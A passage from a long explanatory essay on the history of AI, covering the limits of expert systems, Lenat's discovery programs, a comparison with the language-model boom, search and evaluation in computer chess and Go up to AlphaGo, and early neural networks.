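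The shortage of compute was real. In one university experiment, a robot moving down a corridor needed 15 minutes of calculation for every metre. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it would have needed a computer about 1,300 times as fast. Almost all of this work was vision. The vehicle's navigation rules, of which DARPA expected about 6,500, had to run at 7,000 steps per second, and each step could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 20,000 instructions per step, that comes to 140 million per second, far below what vision required. (The same assumption puts a 1983 expert system running 50 steps per second at 1 million instructions per second, the level at which Moravec says AI programs had been stuck.)

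DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987, before it was due to match landmarks with a map even in simple terrain. The vehicle probably never had the computing that the plan called for, so its cancellation doesn't show that more computing failed to help. The Connection Machine's peak speed was high enough in theory, but the machine was large and hard to use at anything near that speed. DARPA wanted everything to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

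Researchers also lacked methods. According to the plan, programs could recognise objects only in very specific settings, and researchers still had to find techniques to cope with shadows, partly hidden objects and changes of angle. When computers began to steer vehicles across the United States in the 1990s, the typical AI program ran at between 30 and 500 million instructions per second, by Moravec's figures. That is at most a twentieth of DARPA's lowest estimate for the vehicle. The comparison is loose, because following a highway is much easier than crossing open country, but it suggests that better methods could replace a good deal of hardware. The programme contributed to that later success by funding the Navlab vehicles at Carnegie Mellon on which some of the methods were developed.

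Speech recognition made good progress under the same programme. It had an easier start because its first demonstration needed no more computing power than the fastest computers of 1983 had, and even its long-range goal needed only a fiftieth as much as the vehicle's. Speech researchers had also found a way to get knowledge into the machine without writing it as rules. In 1983 DARPA blamed past failures on both slow processors and a poor understanding of how speech sounds vary, and it planned automated methods for acquiring knowledge about sounds, grammar and meaning. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II later acquired much of its knowledge from recordings.

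A program that learns from recordings can learn more on a faster machine, because the machine can process more speech and fit a more detailed model to it. An expert system has no comparable use for the extra compute. This difference is probably the main reason the two fields diverged, although the lower demand for compute may have been enough to give speech its early lead.

### The cost of writing rules

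A knowledge engineer, the person who turned a specialist's expertise into rules, began by interviewing the specialist and drafting some rules. The engineer then ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist which one to change. Faster hardware could shorten the test runs, but the conversations took most of the time. According to DARPA's plan, the slowest part of building an expert system was having the specialist put knowledge into words and then translating those words into a form that a computer could use.

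Feigenbaum thought that the work would stay manageable because a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional. The most famous success, XCON, seemed to prove him right. DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and working out a correct configuration for each order took a long review. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote XCON, also known as R1, and its first release configured orders with 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

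But the products kept changing, and the rules had to change with them. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. If the systems still saved $40 million, that was about $680,000 for each of these staff, which easily justified paying them. Few other companies could afford to do the same. A firm that bought expert-system software to depend less on scarce specialists had to hire a different kind of specialist to maintain the rules, at a time when a shortage had driven up their wages. Suppliers who sold empty inference engines also struggled. Senator explains that customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge about their own business, because acquiring that knowledge was the major cost.

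The programs were also brittle, becoming unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. A human mechanic with no experience of loose cables may still notice one and wonder about it, but the program in the example has no rule for it. Covering every such case by hand would take far more than a few hundred rules, and DARPA was already planning for 30,000.

### Programs that looked for their own rules

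If people were too slow at writing rules, a program might discover them instead. By 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built a discovery program called AM. It began with basic ideas from set theory and a large body of heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One heuristic was to name the overlap between two ideas. AM found that some numbers have exactly two divisors, and by defining the set of such numbers it arrived at the primes. It then restricted addition to primes, found that the results included the even numbers, and proposed what mathematicians know as Goldbach's conjecture.

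After this promising start, AM stopped finding much of interest. Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Heuristics for exploring sets worked poorly in number theory. Lenat's first idea was to have the program explore heuristics as one more subject, using the same methods. This was much harder than he expected.

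The reason lay in how AM stored its ideas. It represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering the code, for instance by removing a step or swapping one function for another. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for a useful concept often gave another useful concept. Heuristics had no such relationship with Lisp. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same alterations to a heuristic "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules".

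A faster machine could have tried more alterations to the heuristics, and a few might have worked, but each attempt took a lot of computing. Testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program had to use the heuristic to produce a batch of concepts and then test those. Lenat changed the representation instead. His next program, Eurisko, split each heuristic into dozens of separate entries for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that changing one entry usually gave a rule that at least made sense. This raised the share of alterations worth trying, so the program could achieve more with each hour of computing.

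In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) found a fault in AM that no amount of computing could have overcome. After rebuilding parts of both programs, Haase examined AM's step from sets to numbers. AM had found that lists can have the same length but different contents. It replaced every item in a list with the letter T, so that all lists of three items became "T T T", and Lenat named the resulting objects "Numbers". The procedure worked by recognising a few simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering items. Its output had no structure of that kind left, so AM could not apply the procedure to it again and used it only once. Haase argued that a discovery program can keep going only if it can feed its new concepts back into the process that made them.

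Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Players designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. The program then ran simulated battles and learned, for example, that heavy armour made energy guns nearly useless. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with it had played the game before, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. The program could use its computing time well here because it could compare fleets by simulating battles, without needing a human to judge them.

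Even so, Eurisko ran out of things to try in the game after some days. Many of its "new" concepts duplicated old ones, and its changes to the code that controlled its own operation always caused bugs. Most of this comes from Lenat's own account. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in an online post that nobody had done follow-up studies of why AM succeeded and failed. Lenat's and Haase's explanations of the mechanism are convincing, but they come from examining the programs, not from a controlled experiment that varied speed and representation separately.

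Lenat took the opposite approach in his next project, Cyc, which began in the mid-1980s as an attempt to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that recording an encyclopedia's worth would take 200 people about ten years. He expected Cyc would then contain enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers, and even to invent new heuristics.

Cyc now has about 30 million rules, more than 60,000 times as many as XCON had at first, but it never began to learn from books and newspapers as Lenat had hoped. According to Communications of the ACM, one reason is that a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. People rely on assumptions that hold in one situation and fail in another, and the more rules a system has, the more chances they have to conflict. Missing knowledge was the bottleneck for many expert systems, but adding rules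 by hand was not enough to remove it. Speech recognition researchers had found a better method than writing rules by hand, but only for a much narrower task.

### Savings, budgets and markets

Expert systems were profitable for some of their users. Sekisui Heim, a Japanese company that makes modular houses, invested about $3.5 million in the technology and estimated in 1994 that it was saving about $8 million a year, enough to recover the investment in a little over five months. Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* reports that thousands of expert systems were by then in routine use around the world. This information comes from a panel led by Feigenbaum, who had founded three companies in the field, but Senator's account of rule processing inside ordinary business software supports the general picture. A narrow program with a stable set of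 rules could be very valuable on a cheap computer, and its owner did not need it to become more capable.

Some disappointments had little to do with knowledge or hardware. Senator points out that programs that diagnosed illnesses did not help doctors much, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. In large companies, several people might work on the same airline reservation over several days, so the database mattered more than the AI. An expert system on its own special machine was awkward to connect to the database.

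Public funding also dried up for reasons other than the programs' performance. The Reagan administration cut budgets, and DARPA's leaders shifted from logical processing to numerical computing for science. But in South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The "AI winter" of those years, when American and British interest collapsed, is therefore a poor measure of what the programs could do.

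These explanations overlap with the shortage of knowledge more than they compete with it. Companies paid high wages, and DEC employed 59 maintainers, to get rules written and updated. If companies could have acquired knowledge cheaply, many more would have been in DEC's position, and the market might have survived the budget cuts. But cheaper knowledge would not have saved the Lisp machines or made diagnosis a larger part of a doctor's day.

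### A comparison with language models

Senator uses this history to ask how the boom in large language models might end. Both booms brought specialized hardware, great excitement among researchers and a rush of companies with pilot projects. The current boom is far larger, though. He puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mostly to research laboratories, while today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside other computing equipment. Cheaper general-purpose machines are therefore less likely to replace AI chips as they replaced Lisp machines.

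Language models benefit more from extra compute than expert systems did because their knowledge comes from a different source. Senator describes language models as another way of capturing knowledge, which they learn from text on the internet. That knowledge can be inaccurate, and people can't easily examine it, whereas a knowledge engineer could trace an expert system's mistake to a particular rule. But developers can use more compute to train a larger model on more text, which gives it knowledge that nobody has to write down as rules. The bottleneck that made faster machines nearly useless to a fault-finding program therefore doesn't apply to language models in the same form.

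The comparison between expert systems and generative AI works better for business than for capability. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Firms that bought expert-system software had similar trouble making it pay. He thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did with expert systems, in a gradual return to realism, or in an "explosion", where the technology meets expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He hopes for the gradual return and thinks it most likely, but doesn't rule out an explosion. He leaves aside the technical debate about what language models can do, so his argument isn't evidence about whether more compute will keep improving them. He also wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, which he thought had made people more sceptical about scaling, and much stronger models have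 appeared since.

The closest technical parallel would be a shortage of useful text, like the one Kim and colleagues created on purpose. Once extra compute stopped helping, their models were in much the same position as an expert system with a fixed set of rules, except that the researchers could still improve the models with the same text by using a better training method.

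## Why did deeper search work in chess but not in Go?

Fast machines helped the theorem prover in Japan's Fifth Generation project because its axioms already contained the knowledge it needed. The rules of chess and Go also contain, in principle, everything a program needs to find the best move, but no computer is remotely fast enough to work through every continuation. A program therefore has to stop partway and estimate who is winning. Chess programs could get a useful estimate largely by counting pieces, and faster machines kept making them stronger. Go programs had no comparable estimate until 2006, and faster machines did little for them.

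### How a program looks ahead

Suppose a program can play move A or move B, and its opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, with higher scores better for itself. The replies to A lead to scores of 3 and 5, and the replies to B lead to 2 and 9. The program assumes its opponent will pick the reply with the lower score, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. It plays A, even though B could lead to a 9. This method is called minimax because the program maximises the score on its own turns and expects the opponent to minimise it. The part of the program that scores the positions at the end of the search is called the evaluation function.

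Programmers measure search depth in plies, each a single move by one player. The branching factor, b, is the number of moves available in a typical position, so looking d plies ahead means scoring about b^d positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, put b at roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. The rapid growth of b^d, called the combinatorial explosion, is the usual explanation for why Go was so hard.

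Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision as minimax with much less work. In the example, the program has already found that A is worth 3 when it scores the first reply to B as 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less, so B can't beat A, and the program doesn't need to score the position worth 9. Pruning saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first. In that case, for an even depth d, it scores only about 2b^(d/2) positions, so it can look nearly twice as far ahead with the same effort.

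| Depth in plies | Chess, no pruning | Chess, best pruning | Go, no pruning | Go, best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 79 | 62,500 | 499 |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 3,199 | 3.9 billion | 124,999 |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 127,999 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 31 million |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10^12 | 5.1 million | 1.5 × 10^19 | 7.8 billion |

With the best pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of the branching factor b, which is 6 in chess and 16 in Go. Ten times the compute adds log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 plies, in chess and log 10 / log 16, or about 0.8, in Go. A thousandfold increase adds 3.9 plies in chess and 2.5 in Go. If an extra ply improved play equally in both games, Go programs would have improved about two-thirds as fast as chess programs, which would be slow but would not look like a stall.

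Sufficient depth was also within reach. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second, a Go program with perfect pruning could search eight plies in about 40 seconds. The chess machine Belle searched about that deep in experiments in the early 1980s, when it was the world computer champion. A real Go program would take longer, because it would not examine moves in the ideal order and Go positions take more work to score. But if Go programs could have scored positions as well as Belle scored chess positions, the hardware of the late 1990s should have made them respectable players.

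### Scoring a position

A simple chess evaluation function adds up the values of the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn, and adjusts for how well placed they are. In Go, the players take turns placing identical stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A single stone is worth very little by itself. To score a position, a program has to judge which groups of stones will avoid capture, and the answer may depend on play elsewhere on the board many moves later. Schaeffer and colleagues call the difficulty of scoring positions a bigger problem than the number of moves.

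The best evidence that they are right is the small version of Go, which beginners often play on a 9-by-9 grid instead of the full 19-by-19. Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, compared games by the number of possible positions and by the size of the tree a program would need to search to solve them. Small-board Go has about 10^40 positions and a tree of 10^85, while chess has 10^50 positions and a tree of 10^123. By these measures small-board Go is easier than chess, but in 2001 its programs were still weak compared with human players, four years after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. Go-moku, a five-in-a-row game, has far more positions than chess, about 10^100 on a 15-by-15 board, yet a program had already solved it.

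Bouzy and Cazenave blamed the complexity of the evaluation function for the weakness of small-board Go programs, and rejected the explanation that far fewer people had worked on small-board Go than on chess. They had little direct proof at the time. But within about a decade, programs with a new way of evaluating positions were playing small-board Go as well as the best humans, which is good evidence that evaluation had been the bottleneck.

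Bouzy and Cazenave also explain why extra speed was hard to use. A Go program of that period ran many small searches just to score one position, for example to check whether a group could escape capture. This left little time to search the whole board, and they thought programmers should use whole-board search only to verify moves chosen by other means.

### What an extra ply is worth in chess

Ken Thompson, who built Belle, measured the value of depth by having the machine play against itself with one side looking a ply further ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of these and later experiments. In Thompson's first set of matches, at depths from 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply was worth an average of 246 rating points. In a second set, which he ran with Joe Condon at 4 to 9 plies, the average was 217. Other researchers found about 200 points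 per ply with their own programs.

If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.3 plies, and each ply adds 200 points, then the increase adds about 260 points. Thompson, Ge and Manso found a similar gain of 242 points, although they compared different programs over six decades, while the 200-point figure comes from a program playing against itself. In an experiment that varied speed directly, the parallel program Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points per doubling over nine successive doublings, with no sign that the gains were declining.

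These results puzzled people who expected extra search to matter less as programs improved. It did seem to matter less in Othello and checkers. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993), by the team behind the checkers champion Chinook, argued from anecdotal evidence that a program eventually reaches a point where more search is not worth the extra computing time, and that checkers programs were close to that point.

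Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, compared all three games and concluded that the steady gains in chess were misleading. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, a companion paper by Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), attributes those gains to the programs' frequent errors. At depths up to 9 plies, chess programs made so many errors that there were always plenty left for the next ply to correct. A checkers program that rarely errs has less to gain from searching deeper. If this is right, the returns in chess would also decline eventually, as the programs made fewer errors.

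The idea is plausible, but the debate rested on very little data. Thompson's matches had only 20 games each. If one side scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, or an advantage of 40 to 480 rating points. With 3,000 games, the interval shrinks to about 177 to 205 points. *Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) reanalysed the published experiments in chess, checkers and Othello and found that none had shown diminishing returns with statistical confidence. The supposed difference between chess and the other games therefore had no firm basis. Heinz estimated that it would take about 400 games per program version to show that returns diminish, and at least 1,000 to measure by how much.

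Heinz then ran an experiment large enough to settle the question for one program. Fritz 6, a leading commercial chess program, played 17,150 games against itself, including 2,500 to check that the setup was fair. In each of the other matches, one side searched one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
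| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain fell by half between the second match and the last. Heinz concluded with 95% confidence that returns were not constant over the whole range, and Haworth, in *Self-Play*, recalculated the figures and found stronger statistical evidence than Heinz had claimed. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, criticised the Chinook team's 40-game checkers matches as too short, but got the same result from much longer matches with his own program.

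The gain per unit of compute can hold steady even as the gain per ply falls. Programs like Fritz spend more time on promising lines and cut others short, so an extra ply takes much less than six times the work. In a later forum discussion, one participant put the value of a ply at only about 50 points, and jack512, in *Computer Chess Strength*, pointed out that selective search gives fewer points per ply but more plies for each doubling of speed. Chess programs had diminishing returns but were nowhere near a plateau. Even at 12 plies, the deeper version of Fritz won three times as often as it lost.

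A 1990 result complicates the idea that a better evaluation function makes search more valuable. Hitech gained 195 points per ply, while Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed, gained 232. The matches had only 16 games each, so the difference may be chance, but it fits the explanation about errors. Many chess mistakes lose a piece within a few moves, and a program that can only count pieces will detect the loss if it searches far enough ahead. Search could therefore replace some of the missing knowledge in chess. In Go, a doomed group may stay on the board for dozens of moves, so counting captured stones after a short search reveals much less.

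### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Under some conditions, deeper search makes decisions worse. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated this with a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had devised for studying search. Each square of the board randomly contains a 1 or a 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, and the second does the same horizontally. They continue until one square is left, and whoever moved last wins if it contains a 1. The natural evaluation function counts the 1s, because a board with more of them is more likely to be a win for the player who moves last.

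Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. With 14 moves left in the game, a program looking one ply ahead is right 60.1% of the time. At four plies this falls to 58.0%, at eight to 56.2%, and at twelve to 50.1%, about the same as chance. Only a search that reaches the end of the game, or comes within one move of it, gives the right answer every time.

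This happens because minimax treats estimates as if they were exact. Each time it takes the highest or lowest of several noisy scores, it tends to pick one with a large error, and it repeats this at every level of the tree. Deeper search does harm in Pearl's game even though the evaluation function becomes more accurate near the end, rising from 59% correct with 15 moves left to 95% with three. This counts against the view, held by some people, that real games escape the problem because their evaluation functions improve in the same way.

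Nau's own explanation was that positions in real games change gradually. A chess player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after the next move, so positions reached from the same parent tend to have similar values. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are unrelated. Nau therefore built a version with the same moves and evaluation function, but in which each position's strength was its parent's plus or minus one. In simulations with 14 moves left, the share of correct decisions rose from 87.7% with a one-ply search to 98.1% with a twelve-ply search.

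Pearl thought real games had too little of this similarity, since a player can ruin almost any chess position with one bad move. He believed those blunders protected minimax instead. They end the game early or lose something obvious, so a program that looks further ahead finds more positions it can score reliably.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko tested these ideas in *Search Versus Knowledge* on a real endgame, White's king and rook against a lone king. They had a database with the exact number of moves to checkmate from every position, so they could add a known amount of random error to a perfect evaluation function and see how search affected the error. Both of the suggested protections were present, since White could blunder easily and neighbouring positions had related values. Even so, minimax scores became no more accurate, or became less accurate, as the search went deeper.

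Yet White played better with deeper search, because minimax had made all the scores too optimistic by roughly the same amount, so the ranking of the moves was still useful. Bratko and his colleagues found that the depth at which this improvement stopped depended on how much error they had added. A program with small errors played almost perfectly without looking ahead. With larger errors, play improved as the search deepened and then levelled off. A program with errors above about three moves could not deliver checkmate within the 50-move limit at any depth they tried, up to 32 plies.

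The evaluation function caused that plateau, and a better function raised it. The endgame is only a tiny part of chess, but Guid and Bratko found a similar effect in more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, where diminishing returns in three chess programs depended partly on the quality of the evaluation function. Full pathology is rarer in real games, but *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where deeper search did harm in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. Go programmers complained that speed did not help, rather than that it made their programs worse. Their situation resembles White's with a very noisy evaluation function.

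### Go programs before 2006

The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that processors doubled in speed every two years, but that this did not help Go programs because the best ones used algorithms that "did not scale well, if at all". At that rate, processors would have become about 700 times faster between 1987, when the annual Ing tournament for Go programs began, and 2006. With ideal pruning, that speed would have let programs search 2.4 plies deeper. If each ply had been worth 200 points, as in chess, Go programs would have gained almost 500 points from hardware alone.

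Go programs did improve over those years, mainly because programmers gave them more knowledge of the game. Bouzy and Cazenave describe early programs that treated each stone as radiating influence over nearby points, followed by programs that reasoned about groups and later ones with large libraries of patterns. Adding this knowledge was much like writing rules for an expert system. In 1998, strong players could still beat programs that had a handicap of 25 to 30 stones, placed on the board before play began. The Ing Foundation offered over $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. When its sponsorship ended after 2001, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more.

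The British Go Association was judging many programs over many years, not measuring one program at several speeds, so its judgement could reflect either a true plateau or small gains that went unnoticed. Thompson, Ge and Manso's figure of 246 points per tenfold increase in compute for Go doesn't contradict that judgement, because they compared different programs and the figure therefore includes gains from better methods.

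### Random games instead of an evaluation function

In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a method now called Monte Carlo tree search, and a French team was working on a very similar one. To score a position, the program plays many games from it to the end, choosing random legal moves for both sides. These games are called playouts. If Black wins 73% of the playouts after one move and 54% after another, the first move looks better for Black. The program needs only the rules, because it is easy to tell who has won when a Go game is over.

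Monte Carlo tree search also decides which moves deserve more playouts. Schaeffer and colleagues break each round into four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves down the tree it has built so far, until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. From there it plays random moves to the end of the game.
3. It records the win or loss at every position it passed through on the way down, and forgets the random moves.
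4. It adds one new position to the tree.

In the first step, the program has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. It usually picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the move's wins, n its playouts, N the playouts for all moves together, and c a constant. Suppose one move has won 60 of 80 playouts and another 12 of 20. With c = 1, the first scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99 and the second 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08, so the next playout goes to the second move. If the second move keeps losing, its score falls and the program returns to the first. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because 7 wins out of 10 is weaker evidence than 65,000 out of 100,000.

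Playouts let Go programs use more speed to evaluate positions more accurately. If Black wins half of all playouts from a position, the typical error in estimating that rate is 5 percentage points with 100 playouts and 0.5 with 10,000. The British Go Association writes that hardware improvements then began to help programmers again.

Monte Carlo tree search both replaced the evaluation function and searched more selectively than minimax. But random playouts were useful even without the new kind of tree. In 2001, Bouzy and Cazenave already reported that a very simple program based on random games could beat much more complicated ones on the small board. This suggests that the change in evaluation accounted for a good part of the improvement.

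The handicaps at which programs beat strong players on the full board show how quickly they improved:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Go++ | Mid-level amateur (5 kyu) | 9 |
| 2008 | MoGo | Professional (8 dan) | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Professional (4 dan) | 8 |
| 2010 | MoGo, Many Faces of Go | Professionals | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, top professional | 4 |
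| 2013 | Zen | Top professional | 3 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | None |

The British Go Association warns that professionals may not have taken all of these exhibition games seriously. Hardware was not all that mattered, since MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer in 2008 and Crazy Stone on an 8-core personal computer.

Progress then slowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2014. The best programs at that time played the full game about as well as very strong amateurs. That year Crazy Stone lost a match without handicap to the German amateur champion Franz-Jozef Dickhut, after winning the first game by 1.5 points. Zen played Dickhut in 2015 with almost the same outcome. On the small board, however, programs using the same method already matched the best professionals. The size of the full board therefore mattered, but mainly after playouts had removed the first obstacle.

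More playouts reduce random error, but they don't correct a mistake that random players make consistently. Suppose White can save a group only by replying at one particular point out of twenty. Random play finds that reply one time in twenty, so the group dies in about 95% of playouts, even though any competent player would save it. Running a million playouts would only bring the estimate closer to 95%. The program can correct its estimate once the tree includes the saving move, but if White needs ten exact replies in a row, the tree may never reach the end of the sequence.

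*Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go* (Fernando and Müller, 2013) studied how many blunders the program Fuego made in its playouts and how many points those blunders lost. Programmers had begun to make playouts less random, for instance by having the program defend stones that were about to be captured or consult a library of small patterns. These changes helped, but they required programmers to write Go knowledge by hand again.

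### AlphaGo's learned evaluation

AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned that knowledge. It combined Monte Carlo tree search with two kinds of neural network. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) summarises the design used by such programs, in which a policy network suggests moves and a value network evaluates positions. The policy network reduces the effective branching factor because the program spends little time on moves that the network rates as poor. The value network does the job that hand-written functions had done badly and random playouts only moderately well.

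A common formula for choosing which branch to explore is Q + cP√N/(1 + n), where Q is the average value found so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. With N = 100 and c = 1, an untried move with P = 0.20 gets a bonus of 2, while one with P = 0.001 gets 0.01. The program will usually take a very long time to try the second move. In a position with 250 legal moves, this lets the program focus on a few without ruling out the rest.

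AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. A later version won 60 fast games in a row against top professionals. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and studied no human games. Within 40 days of training, it was stronger than the original AlphaGo. It learned to judge positions by playing against itself, which improved its evaluation function in a way that faster alpha-beta search or more random playouts could not have.

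AlphaGo addressed both traditional obstacles in Go, but it also needed far more training compute than earlier programs had used. Its victories therefore don't show how much each network contributed. The earlier improvement on the small board is clearer evidence that evaluation had limited Go programs.

### Search with a fixed evaluator

*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, July 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of search from that of evaluation. Alsakka trained a small chess network with 3.45 million parameters, then kept it unchanged while giving the program more time to search. Without search, the network had a rating of 2448 on a scale based on games against the chess program Stockfish. With 800 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search per move, the rating rose to 2734. Most further doublings added about 55 to 65 points, and the rating reached 2967 at 12,800 rounds.

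From 800 rounds onwards, this is about 190 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute, somewhat less than the historical figure for chess programs. The gains did not plateau over the sixteenfold range. So even a small, fixed evaluation function can support a lot of useful search if it is good enough.

The search method also mattered. When Alsakka used alpha-beta search with the same network, the rating reached 2575 at six plies and 2513 at seven. He argues that searching every line to the same depth amplifies the network's errors, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over them. This agrees with the theory of pathology, but the apparent plateau rests on two measurements with a margin of error of about 100 points. The overall rise with Monte Carlo search is better supported, although its margins are also wide and the ratings are not comparable with those of human players.

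Alsakka ran into the problem with small samples that Heinz had warned about. A modified search seemed to match the ordinary one's strength in about a fifth of the computing time, but the ratings had a margin of error of 89 points. When the two versions played thousands of games against each other, the modified search was about 200 points weaker with the same number of rounds and no better with the same amount of time.

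Gaining strength by improving the network was harder than gaining it by searching with the network. Eight times as much training data added about 90 points, and making the network up to twice as large added nothing measurable. Alsakka also tried to improve the network through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had done, but on two desktop computers it did not get past the level it had reached by learning from Stockfish's evaluations. He expects a different result with far more compute. If he is right, a programmer with too little compute could conclude that self-play doesn't work, just as Go programmers with a poor evaluation function could conclude that search doesn't.

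## What were neural networks missing before 2012?

AlphaGo judged Go positions with neural networks, a technology that dates from the 1950s. Until 2012, these networks had too little computing power, too few labelled examples and poor methods for training many layers. People still disagree about which of these problems held the networks back most. The earliest limit was the only one that no amount of computing power could have overcome.

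### The perceptron and exclusive-or

A perceptron, the kind of network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't, and it learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. A perceptron with one layer of weights can't learn exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t:

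- Inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so t ≥ 0. Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must give 1, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t.
- Inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, which contradicts the line above.

Without a middle layer, a network would get at most three of the four cases right, even if a faster computer tested a billion times as many weights. A network with a middle layer can get all four right. One middle unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on when both are, and the output is 1 when only the first unit is on.

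Networks with several layers were hard to train. According to *A brief history of deep learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, Marvin Minsky's book on perceptrons showed that useful networks need several layers, but Rosenblatt's learning rule does not work for them. The rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for a unit in a middle layer.

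Neural networks then disappeared from mainstream AI teaching. According to Communications of the ACM, the major textbooks of the period covered only symbolic methods, which manipulate facts and rules. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich devoted two sentences to programs that start from a random network, and said none had met with "any degree of success".

### Backpropagation and vanishing gradients

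Backpropagation made it possible to train the middle layers. The program measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the network, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that each round makes only small changes, so training may take millions or billions of examples. The method therefore needs a lot of computing even when it works perfectly.

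Several people invented backpropagation independently. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton recalls that he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams came up with it in 1981, but dropped it because it did badly on the first problem they tried. In 1985 Hinton went back to that problem and found that it worked quite well.

Backpropagation still worked poorly in networks with many layers, partly because of the units. *Learning sets of filters*, an early paper on backpropagation, gives a unit's output as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the unit's total input. Its slope is y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope and by a weight at each layer. If the weights along a path equal 1, less than a thousandth of the gradient remains after five layers and less than a millionth after ten,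 so the layers nearest the input barely change during training.

Larger weights don't solve this. A weight of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but large weights also push units towards outputs of 0 or 1, where the slope is much smaller (about 0.01 at an output of 0.99).

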